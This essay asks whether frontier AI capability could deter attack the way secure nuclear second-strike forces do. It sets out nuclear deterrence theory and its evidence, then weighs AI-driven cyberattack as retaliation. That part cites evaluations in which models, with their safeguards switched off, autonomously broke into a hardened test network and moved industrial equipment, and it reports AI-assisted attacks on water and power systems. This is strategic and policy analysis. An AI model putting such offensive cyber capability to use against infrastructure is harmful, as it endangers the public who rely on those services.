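# Whether frontier AI capability can deter the way secure nuclear second-strike forces do

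## Why do secure nuclear second-strike forces deter?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war with each other, and some scholars think the weapons are the main reason. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, together with the computing power needed to run them at scale. To judge whether it could protect a state from attack in the way nuclear weapons do, we need to know why nuclear weapons deter, and their destructive power is only part of the explanation.

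### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A state can deter an attacker by making the attack look likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, however well the attack goes (deterrence by punishment). The political scientist Kenneth Waltz used "deterrence" only for punishment and called denial "defence". Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave the Maginot Line, the belt of forts that France built against Germany, as an example of pure defence, because it was meant to stop an army but could not punish anyone. A purely deterrent force offers no protection against an attack. It works only by making the attacker expect to lose more than the attack could gain.

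Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that before nuclear weapons, a state's power to punish depended on how well its opponent could defend. An army generally had to defeat the opposing army before it could reach the country behind it. A long-range missile can reach that country without a prior victory. It covers 7,500 miles in about half an hour, and for most of the flight the defender can't tell real warheads from decoys. The defender can tell them apart in the last minute, but by then even a successful interception may set off an explosion that levels the city below. A country that is losing on the battlefield can therefore still destroy the winner's cities.

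A state threatened by nuclear missiles can try to destroy them before its enemy launches them. Strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces a counterforce strike, and a first strike when it opens the nuclear exchange. A second-strike force can survive such an attack and still retaliate.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation (a research institute that advised the US Air Force), argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that many people were badly wrong to assume that any two nuclear powers would have secure second-strike forces more or less automatically. He discussed an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who imagined that the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere held that a Soviet attack would still be madness, since ten hydrogen bombs can ruin a country.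 Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would almost certainly never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand being inside the fireball, a bomber's chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

To deter, a force must be able to strike back after the worst attack the enemy can make, and Wohlstetter counted six hurdles it has to clear. It has to run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms setting it off. It has to survive the attack. Somebody has to decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews. The bombers or missiles then have to reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have dispersed, reinforced or evacuated. Losses at these hurdles multiply. If four-fifths of a force clears each of the last five, only about a third of it (0.8 to the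 fifth power) destroys its targets. The attacker also chooses when to strike, so it can wait until one of the hurdles is unusually hard to clear.

Governments eventually overcame much of this difficulty by putting missiles in submarines. Slantchev describes the American "triad" of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, each of which had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union on its own. Submarines are by far the hardest of the three to destroy in a surprise attack, though their crews are also the hardest to reach with orders. Wohlstetter had warned against treating submarine missiles as a guaranteed solution, but Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, judges that the oceans are still opaque enough to keep such a force invulnerable.

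### Waltz's argument

Waltz's argument takes forces of this kind for granted and asks what they do to the calculations of leaders.

The outcomes of wars fought without nuclear weapons are hard to foresee, because so much depends on allies, morale and luck. Waltz thought this uncertainty often makes governments less careful, since each side can hope to win and the loser usually survives. In 1914 Germany and France believed their forces were evenly matched, but both hoped for victory and neither tried very hard to avoid the war. Japan attacked in 1941 even though it could win only if a series of possible but not very likely events all went its way. Waltz argued that leaders don't have to be insane to take such a gamble, so long as defeat looks distant and the damage from it looks limited.

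When both sides have nuclear weapons, they face a different kind of uncertainty. "In a nuclear world, one is uncertain about surviving or being annihilated," Waltz wrote. A war might stay limited, but nobody can count on that, and this kind of doubt doesn't encourage anyone to fight.

Nuclear deterrence does not depend on accurate estimates of the damage, and this point matters most for any comparison with another technology. To forecast a conventional campaign, a general staff has to compare two armies closely, and a modest error can turn the expected victory into a defeat. A nuclear forecast only requires counting the warheads the enemy can deliver, because the country stands to lose at least that many cities. Whether it would lose two cities or ten makes little difference to what its government will risk, so even a wide error in the estimate leads to the same decision.

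Strategists call the harm needed to deter an attack "unacceptable damage", meaning harm so great that no gain from attacking could make up for it. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, at various times set the level for the Soviet Union at a fifth to a quarter of its population and a half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such figures absurdly high, and asked whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. Slantchev summarises a 1962 medical study of what one bomb could do, a hypothetical 20-megaton explosion over Boston, far larger than any weapon the United States deploys today. Of 2.8 million people in the city, a million die within minutes, another 1.1 million suffer fatal injuries, and about 200,000 escape serious harm.

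Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes deterrence to the mutual and rapid destruction a nuclear war could bring, as well as to its scale. Scale alone is not enough, since the world wars were also enormously destructive and leaders still started them. In a nuclear war, neither side would escape the devastation, so even the "winner" would have done better to make the concessions that would have avoided the war. The devastation could also happen within hours. A conventional war takes much longer to do comparable damage, which leaves time to negotiate once the losses look intolerable. It also lets leaders hope to win quickly and with limited losses, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967.

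An old puzzle remains about whether a state would carry out the threat. Retaliating after an attack saves nobody and may provoke further nuclear strikes, so an aggressor might bet that a sensible victim would hold back. Waltz answered that no government can be sure another will behave sensibly after losing its cities, and an aggressor that bets wrong loses everything. The possibility of retaliation is therefore enough to deter. Waltz added that a state defending its own territory will usually care more about it than a state trying to take it, and that both states know this.

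From this Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries makes war less likely, a view that made the paper famous and that scholars call proliferation optimism. Waltz restated the contrast between conventional and nuclear logic in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) and kept to it in a late essay, *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, which held that arsenals could shrink to very small numbers without changing the military relations of states, provided they stayed at or above the second-strike level. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, reduces the optimists' case to two claims: the harm from nuclear war is so large and so obvious that any leader will avoid risking it, and forces that can survive an attack are easy to build. Critics dispute both. The most prominent is Sagan, who doubts in the debate book *The Spread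 of Nuclear Weapons* that military organisations will do what the theory requires.

### The crystal ball effect

The claim that the costs are *obvious* is called the crystal ball effect. Writers on deterrence usually trace it to *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), by Carnesale and the Harvard Nuclear Study Group. Joseph Nye, who co-wrote that book, credits the image to his own *Nuclear Ethics* (1986).

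Nye retells a thought experiment about the leaders of August 1914. If they could have looked into a crystal ball and seen 1918, with tens of millions dead, four empires gone and themselves off their thrones, they might well not have gone to war. Nuclear weapons give leaders something like that crystal ball, because the consequences of using them are so clear beforehand.

The crystal ball shows a leader that war would end in their own ruin, but not who would win or how the fighting would go. A leader can see that ruin without trusting an intelligence estimate or following a technical argument. The leaders of 1914 had plenty of forecasts, but all of them were open to dispute.

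Nye also warns that crystal balls can shatter. Deterrence needs some real prospect of use, because a weapon that nobody could ever use would deter nobody, and that prospect creates a risk of accident.

### How sure does an attacker have to be?

Waltz argued that a state can sensibly attack in a conventional world if success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if success is assured.

Suppose a state is thinking about a disarming first strike. With probability *p* the strike succeeds, meaning that it cuts the possible reply down to something the attacker can live with, and the attacker gains *V*. Otherwise it fails, and the attacker suffers retaliation costing *D*. Count staying at peace as zero. The expected value of attacking is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*, which is positive only if

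*p* > *D* / (*V* + *D*).

If the gain from a successful strike is 1 and the harm from retaliation is 100, the attacker needs to be more than 99% sure of success. If the harm is only 0.5, the attacker needs to be more than 33% sure. To account for doubt about the victim's will to retaliate, the right-hand column below assumes that a failed strike brings retaliation only half the time, and otherwise neither gain nor loss.

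| Cost of retaliation (gain = 1) | Confidence needed if retaliation is certain | Confidence needed if retaliation is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% |

Two of Waltz's claims follow almost directly from this. The first is that errors in estimating damage do not matter. If *D* is around 100, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction moves the required confidence only between 98% and 99.5%, a difference no real planner could detect. If *D* is around 0.5, the same error moves it between 20% and 50%, and the decision may depend on whose estimate the leader believes. The second claim is that a mere possibility of retaliation deters. In the bottom row, halving the chance of retaliation lowers the required confidence by only one percentage point.

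A 99% chance of success is also hard to reach, because the strike has to destroy the whole force. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an attack on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90% of them, but would not guarantee all. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of ten missiles, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, it needs a chance of about 99.9% against each.

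The formula also makes it easier to see where Waltz and Wohlstetter disagree. Both think a force has to survive. Waltz thinks this is easy because warheads are small, light and simple to hide, and he thinks no military adviser could honestly promise a perfect strike. Wohlstetter thinks that *p* can come very close to 1 against a carelessly based force. He adds that the attacker's uncertainty matters, not the defender's, and that an attacker who has watched the other side for years may have little of it. Wohlstetter seems to be right about bombers at a few known airfields, and Waltz about submarines at sea. So however large the damage term is, a force will fail to deter an attacker who is sure enough of destroying it.

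The calculation simplifies by valuing peace at zero, but a frightened government may expect peace to be worse than that. Jervis notes that starting a war one expects to lose can be rational if not fighting looks worse. If a government expects waiting to lead to a loss of *W*, the chance of success needed to justify a strike falls to (*D* − *W*) / (*V* + *D*). With *D* at 100 and *W* at 50, a strike makes sense at roughly even odds. This is the reasoning behind a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Waltz replied that other states take great care not to make a nuclear power desperate. That may be so, but nuclear weapons can't guarantee that governments will behave this way.

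### Five conditions

On this account, secure nuclear forces deter because they meet five conditions at once, and anything meant to deter in the same way has to meet them too.

1. **The damage is vast and close to certain.** If retaliation gets through, no skill or luck on the attacker's part makes it bearable. This is what keeps *D* so far above *V* that the exact figure stops mattering.

2. **The force survives attack.** Enough of it has to come through a first strike, receive its orders and reach its targets. Waltz adds that it must be able to do so without firing early on what may be a false alarm. When all this holds, an attacker faces assured retaliation: the near-certainty of a devastating reply, whatever it does first.

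3. **The rival can see it.** A capability that the other side doesn't know about, or doesn't believe in, restrains nobody. Nuclear forces are convenient here, because a state can show that it has the weapons without showing where they are. Waltz imagines a small power that deploys ten real warheads and ten dummies and lets its neighbours guess at a larger number.

4. **The threat is believable.** The rival has to think that retaliation might really come. This is easiest when a state's own survival is at stake and gets harder as the stakes shrink. Waltz doubted, for instance, that nuclear weapons would protect land whose ownership is in dispute, since few would believe that a state would risk destruction to keep it.

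5. **The force keeps its value when the rival improves.** In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with its longer range and heavier guns, made every older battleship obsolete, because battleships fight battleships. Missiles do not fight missiles. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Waltz quotes on this, wrote of "weapons that do not have to fight their like": a newer and better type on the other side does not make them useless. An old missile that gets through destroys a city as thoroughly as a new one. There are limits to this. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence, and the old missile still has to survive an attack by the new ones. A rival that learned to find hidden submarines, or to shoot down warheads reliably, would take away the value of the force without matching it weapon for weapon.

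## How well does the nuclear record bear the argument out?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear-armed states have very rarely fought each other even with conventional weapons. Waltz's argument predicts this, but so do other explanations, and the same decades contain crises and wars that a strong version of the argument would rule out. Because the nuclear record falls short of the theory, it would be unfair to hold AI to the theoretical standard.

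### Disputes in which both sides expect the other to yield

In Waltz's account, one state considers attacking another and is deterred by the victim's weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks many wars don't start that way. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?* (*The National Interest*, 2002), he gives the example of 1939. Hitler wasn't trying to start a war with Britain at that point, and Britain didn't want one either. War came because each hoped the other would back down over Poland and neither did.

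When both sides have nuclear weapons, their leaders may agree with Waltz that a government will give way rather than risk nuclear attack, unless its vital interests are at stake. Either leader can then conclude that an ultimatum is safe because the other side will yield. If both conclude this, neither will yield. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, warned in 1961 that persuading both sides that neither will fight is a quick route to nuclear war.

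A variant of the earlier first-strike formula shows why enormous damage doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a government stands firm in a dispute. With probability *q* the rival yields, and the government gains *V*. Otherwise both stand firm, and there is a chance *r* that the crisis ends in a nuclear war costing *D*. Count backing down, or a crisis that fizzles out, as zero. Standing firm then pays if

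*q* > *rD* / (*V* + *rD*).

The gain is still 1 and the loss from war still 100. If war were certain when neither side yielded, the government would need to be 99% sure that its rival would yield for a bluff to be worthwhile. If the chance of war were 1%, it would need to be only 50% sure, and at 0.1%, about 9%. So a leader who would never attack deliberately may still find a dangerous bluff worthwhile, and the bluff looks better the more certain the leader is that the rival is terrified.

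The strategist Thomas Schelling called such confrontations contests in risk-taking. Before nuclear weapons, the weaker side tended to give way, and both sides could roughly tell from the military balance which side that was. When both sides have invulnerable nuclear forces, the balance matters little, so the side more willing to risk war wins. Trachtenberg expects this to reward recklessness. This is a deeper objection than Sagan's doubts about military organisations, because better-run armed forces would not solve the problem.

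Trachtenberg's evidence comes from the early Cold War. In 1962 American leaders accepted a showdown over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, although Rusk had said at the outset that it could well lead to general war. Trachtenberg thinks they would probably have invaded at the end of October if there had been no settlement, even though they believed some of the missiles were ready to fire. His evidence also counts against Waltz's claim that having nuclear weapons makes a state cautious. Soviet policy quickly hardened after the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, and the winter of 1950–51 was one of the darkest of the Cold War.

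Both cases count against Waltz's claim that a few bombs are enough to make everyone careful. They are weaker evidence against the claim about secure second-strike forces, because on Trachtenberg's own account the United States kept clear nuclear superiority until about 1963. The 1949 case also looks weaker when the data cover a longer period. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) finds that conflict between the two superpowers rose after the United States got the bomb in 1945, with no clear further jump once the Soviet Union had it too.

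Trachtenberg credits the calmer period after 1963 to political understandings that the superpowers had reached by then. But American superiority ended at about the same time, so we can't really tell from the superpower record whether the understandings or the end of superiority kept the peace.

### Would the peace have held without the bomb?

Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the postwar world might have turned out much the same without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and leaders who remembered it had little need of nuclear weapons to make them fear another world war. Mueller accepts that memory alone is not enough, since the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. But after 1945 the only states capable of starting a world war were the United States and the Soviet Union, and both were fairly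 content with what they held. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over conquest on Hitler's model. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily grow into an intolerable one, whether or not nuclear weapons were used.

Mueller disputes the usual reply that only American bombs kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. He argues that a successful invasion would have left the Soviet Union where Japan was after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from mobilising and wearing it down. Soviet leaders knew what American industry could do, because it had supplied them during the Second World War with 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and more than half a pound of food per soldier per day.

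Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb, so this argument can't be settled. It does show that the bomb was not the only thing restraining the superpowers. But Mueller's explanation depends on leaders believing that a war would escalate, and he notes that those who started both world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. Jervis pointed out that nuclear weapons make that hope much harder to hold than conventional weapons do. Mueller's other causes also apply to two satisfied powers at a particular time, so they explain little about India and Pakistan, which both claim Kashmir.

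### Smaller wars

Safety from total war may make smaller wars more likely. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox and usually trace it to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who argued in 1965 that two sides will feel freer to start a conventional war if both know that neither can disarm the other. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four recent books on nuclear weapons, recalls that Eisenhower had already told his National Security Council in 1958 of a suggestion, which he doubted, that mutual deterrence was an umbrella for small wars. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, supports Snyder with a formal model in which a temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely.

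The standard example is the Kargil War. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces seized positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to recover them without crossing the line, and Pakistan eventually withdrew. The fighting killed about a thousand people. Correlates of War, a widely used dataset, lists it as the only war between two nuclear-armed states.

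Kargil fits the paradox, but it also fits a different theory by the political scientist Robert Powell, which Bailo and Goldsmith use. In Powell's model, a challenger that uses more force is more likely to win a limited war but also more likely to set off a nuclear one. Pakistan is weaker than India but cares more about Kashmir. The danger of escalation stops India from using its full strength, so Pakistan can make a small attack that India's army would otherwise deter. In this account, Pakistan could attack because total war was likely enough to worry India, whereas Snyder's reasoning depends on total war being very unlikely.

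India's reasons for holding back are disputed. V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief at the time, said that political leaders wanted international support for India's case. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have mattered that much when the public was angry and an election was coming, so he infers that Pakistan's arsenal was the main reason. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to decide between the two explanations on the available evidence.

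India showed less restraint in 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir that April, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May India struck targets in Pakistan itself and in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Nuclear weapons did not prevent direct attacks on a nuclear power's home territory. The fighting stopped well short of an invasion, but as in 1999, it is hard to say how much nuclear weapons contributed to that restraint.

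### Counting the wars

Statistical studies compare many cases, and two of the best known reach very different results. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) examined pairs of states year by year, controlling for other likely causes of war. The odds of war fell sharply when both states had nuclear weapons but rose when only one did. Rauchhaus also found more risk-taking in low-level disputes between nuclear powers, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

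Using different methods, Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight a war, nor significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, compares the estimates as ratios: the odds of war between two non-nuclear states divided by the odds between two nuclear ones. A ratio above 1 means that nuclear pairs are more peaceful.

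| Test | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | about 2.7 million | 893,000 to 8,531,000 |
| Bell and Miller, Kargil not counted as a war | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Bell and Miller, Kargil counted as a war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

The figure in the millions comes from a statistical problem called separation. Rauchhaus's data contain no war between two nuclear powers. When an event never happens in one group, a standard regression has no finite best estimate, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated odds for that group fall towards zero. Steward faults Rauchhaus for ignoring this problem, and the figure probably doesn't measure anything.

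Bell and Miller used the Firth method, a correction that pulls extreme estimates back to finite values. The correction has its own drawback, which is that it can make pairs of nuclear states look more prone to war than other pairs even when they have fought no wars. *Separation and Rare Events* illustrates this with Rauchhaus's data, which contain 62 wars in about 455,000 pair-years where at least one state lacked nuclear weapons, and none in 805 pair-years where both had them. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the correction amounts to adding half a case to every cell of the table. The rate for nuclear pairs becomes half a war in about 800 pair-years, which is some four and a half times the rate for other pairs, 62.5 wars in 455,000.

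The nuclear record contains little data. At the general rate of war, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.1 wars, so there would usually be none by chance alone. Adding one war moves Bell and Miller's estimate from one side of 1 to the other, and Steward notes that whether Kargil counts as a war depends on about a hundred battlefield deaths.

The general rate may also be the wrong comparison. It includes pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which had no reason to fight, while India and Pakistan would be at high risk with or without the bomb. A test against that baseline could easily miss a real restraining effect on rivals. It could also lead researchers to attribute low-level conflict to nuclear weapons when the rivals would have had it anyway.

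Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better baseline for three nuclear rivalries. For each, they made an artificial comparison pair, a weighted mix of real pairs chosen to match the rivals' record of conflict before both had nuclear weapons. They then compared how much the two pairs fought after that point, using data up to 2010. India and Pakistan fought more than their comparison pair, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though that last comparison covers only a few years.

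Studies of how nuclear states fare against all opponents are a little more encouraging. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, though crises were about as frequent. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2022) found that other states were less likely to target nuclear powers in military disputes, and that earlier evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners was not robust.

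### The fear of losing control

Waltz belonged to a school whose theory of the "nuclear revolution" held that once both sides can retaliate, neither can win, so arms races, allies and strategic territory should matter much less. The four books Avey reviews, by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, all start from the fact that states did not behave this way. The superpowers went on competing for decades. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) adds that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack because neither expected the other to show restraint.

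The critics think governments had good reasons. An arsenal's ability to survive a first strike has varied over time, so a government can't assume it will last. Lieber and Press argue that a small, vulnerable arsenal discourages attack in peacetime but becomes a prime target once a war starts. It is also often unclear who is defending the status quo, and nuclear weapons can free a state to pursue ambitions it already had. Yet all four books accept that nuclear weapons make major war between their owners less likely.

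Avey argues that even if the critics are right about everything else, this part should still hold because leaders fear *inadvertent* escalation: nuclear use that senior leaders did not intend, through accident, false alarm, unauthorised action or misperception. Leaders can't count on perfect control of their forces. If they could, the paradox would have a strong effect, because they could fight a conventional war knowing that neither side would choose suicide.

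One objection is that leaders who can't control their own forces may not be able to stop a crisis either. Another is that if fear of losing control were strong enough to prevent wars, it should prevent crises too. Avey replies that the danger and leaders' awareness of it both grow as war approaches, because forces go on alert, complicated procedures begin, and leaders discover what their orders actually do. Kennedy said "there's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word" after an American U-2 spy plane accidentally strayed into Soviet territory during the Cuban crisis.

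Kargil fits this account reasonably well. The remote location, India's command arrangements and clear limits on both sides kept the risk of losing control low, and a war did happen. India held back from widening the war, the step that carried the greatest risk. Avey calls the argument preliminary, and one war can't confirm it. If it is right, nuclear peace depends partly on a danger that leaders could come to underestimate.

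The claim that nuclear weapons deter all-out attack is the best-supported part of Waltz's case, since even recent critics accept it. The evidence is still thin. Steward counts three crises that could really have led to nuclear war (Cuba in 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and Kargil). If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all three would still have been about 73%. The claim that nuclear weapons deter conflict in general has much weaker support. Egypt, Syria and Argentina all attacked nuclear-armed states or their territories, and India and Pakistan have fought each other while both had nuclear weapons. A fair test for frontier AI is therefore whether it could make an all-out attack on its owner look ruinous, even if smaller conflicts would continue.

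## What could frontier AI do to an attacker, and how surely?

If three nuclear warheads survive a first strike and get through, the attacker can lose three cities, and no expert disputes how severe that loss would be. Frontier AI can hurt an attacker only through something else, such as a break-in to a computer network, a fleet of drones, or a weapon it helps to design. So we need to check whether each of these meets the first condition, that the damage is vast and close to certain.

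The most ambitious claim for AI comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that constant AI-driven innovation could probably always let the United States answer an attack with consequences the aggressor would find unacceptable. Their claim is partly about weapons that don't exist yet, so it is easier to judge after looking at the means of retaliation that already exist.

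### The case for cyberattack as punishment

Rich countries run their electricity, water, payments and hospitals on networked computers. An attack on thousands of these systems at once has needed thousands of skilled people, or a few people working for years. If AI models can do the work, computing power becomes the limit on an attack's size. A state facing conquest could then threaten to disable much of the invader's infrastructure within days.

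The best evidence that models can break into well-defended networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had reported that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

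The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, many poorly defended, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. At $168 each, one attempt on every system would cost about $26 million, less than one modern fighter aircraft. Real utilities differ too much for this to be a forecast, but at that price labour no longer looks like the main constraint.

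AI models have also made progress in attacking industrial machinery, as well as office networks. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen. A larger test by the security firm Frenos, which only required models to plan attacks, had more uneven results. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the ten models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, but three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32%.

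Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a real enemy's network would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. An error in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks the results could improve with better tools, larger budgets or a human steering the model, all of which a government would have.

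### What the attacks of 2026 did

Real attackers used AI throughout the second half of 2026. In late July hackers hit water systems in several American states. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the attack as coordinated. Some utilities told residents to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and ran them by hand. By early August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, but *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (ABC News, 2026) found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment.

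Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Britain's wider power supply was not affected. American officials said that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that figured prominently in the water attacks. Experts told Sabin that AI had mainly reduced the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses.

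Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, software that carries out long tasks by itself. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

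On 5 December the FBI warned of largely automated campaigns, under way since at least October, against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes intrusions that run from scouting a network to stealing its data. American agencies now have to call AI "super intelligence". Data theft is serious but falls far short of wrecking a power grid. The FBI did not say who was responsible. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

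These incidents are a lower bound on what AI can do. The NCSC attributed the autumn attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A week later, on the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC sounded much more alarmed about frontier models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A government that used such models with full effort, against targets it had studied for years, would surely do more damage than the hackers of 2026 did, but deterrence depends on whether it would do enough.

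### From an intrusion to national ruin

Getting into a network is only the first of many steps. The attacker has to reach the machinery as well as the office computers, and then break something that engineers can't restart the next day. It has to defeat the fallback, which at the American water utilities was running the plant by hand. It has to do this in so many places at once that repair crews and spare parts run out, and keep it up until people start dying for lack of water, heat or medicine. Losses at each step multiply, as they do across Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a retaliating bomber force.

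Cyberattacks also tend to fail together. If ten warheads survive a first strike and each independently has a 50% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one arrives is 99.9%. But if a state has prepared ten thousand intrusions that all rely on the same software flaw, and there is a 50% chance that the enemy has fixed it, there is a 50% chance that they all fail. Preparing another ten thousand that rely on the same flaw doesn't reduce that chance.

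AI could reduce this problem by finding many unrelated flaws. Ten separate routes of attack, each able to cripple a country, would be as reliable as the ten warheads. But nobody has shown even one such route, and some defences would work against all ten. Before it attacks, a country that expects retaliation can disconnect vital systems, staff them for manual operation and put its engineers on alert, but it has no comparable way to prepare a city for a nuclear explosion.

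A small chance of catastrophe might still deter an attacker. On the earlier scale, the attacker hopes to gain 1 and would lose 100 to nuclear retaliation. Suppose that it would usually lose only 0.5 to AI retaliation, but might lose 100 if everything went wrong for it.

| Chance that AI retaliation is catastrophic | Expected cost of retaliation | Confidence the attacker needs in its first strike |
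|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 37% |

A leader who believed the top row would be almost as cautious as if they faced nuclear weapons, but if they believed the bottom row, they might gamble. Unlike in the nuclear case, the decision therefore depends on the leader's estimate. No cyberattack has ever ruined a country, so there is no record to help distinguish a 10% chance from a 0.1% one.

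### Why cyber threats make poor promises

Political scientists doubted that cyberattacks could work as punishment well before today's models existed. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the harm they do is mostly temporary, so it matters only if a state uses conventional force to exploit the disruption before the victim recovers. He also noted that a state has to reveal something about its cyber capability to make rivals believe in it. A rival that learns which flaw the threat relies on can fix the flaw, whereas a missile still works after a rival has seen it.

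Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan reached a similar conclusion in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), that cyber power has limited coercive value by itself but more when combined with other kinds of power. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), they added that a state may not have a suitable attack ready when it wants to retaliate, and that the attacks it does have are uncertain and often small in effect. The water attacks fit this, since Musheno (2026) found in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* that they had taken months to prepare.

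AI weakens the objection about preparation. The models that beat Zero Energy typically took at most about two days to find their own way in, so a state might not need to maintain access to its targets for years in advance. It might only need its models, and the computers to run them, to survive the first strike.

It is harder to say whether AI also weakens the objection about fixable flaws, because defenders use AI too. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, points out that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. He thinks AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

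The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defence has no such signal, and a defensive mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a human has to weigh each step. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his judgement that autonomous defence is not yet ready to rely on.

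Both effects are probably real. A state with frontier models is more likely than before to find some way to hurt a large country, but any particular attack it has prepared is likely to stop working sooner. That is good enough for harassment, where almost any target will do, but it is a weak basis for threatening to ruin a country in retaliation, because the enemy chooses when the retaliation must happen.

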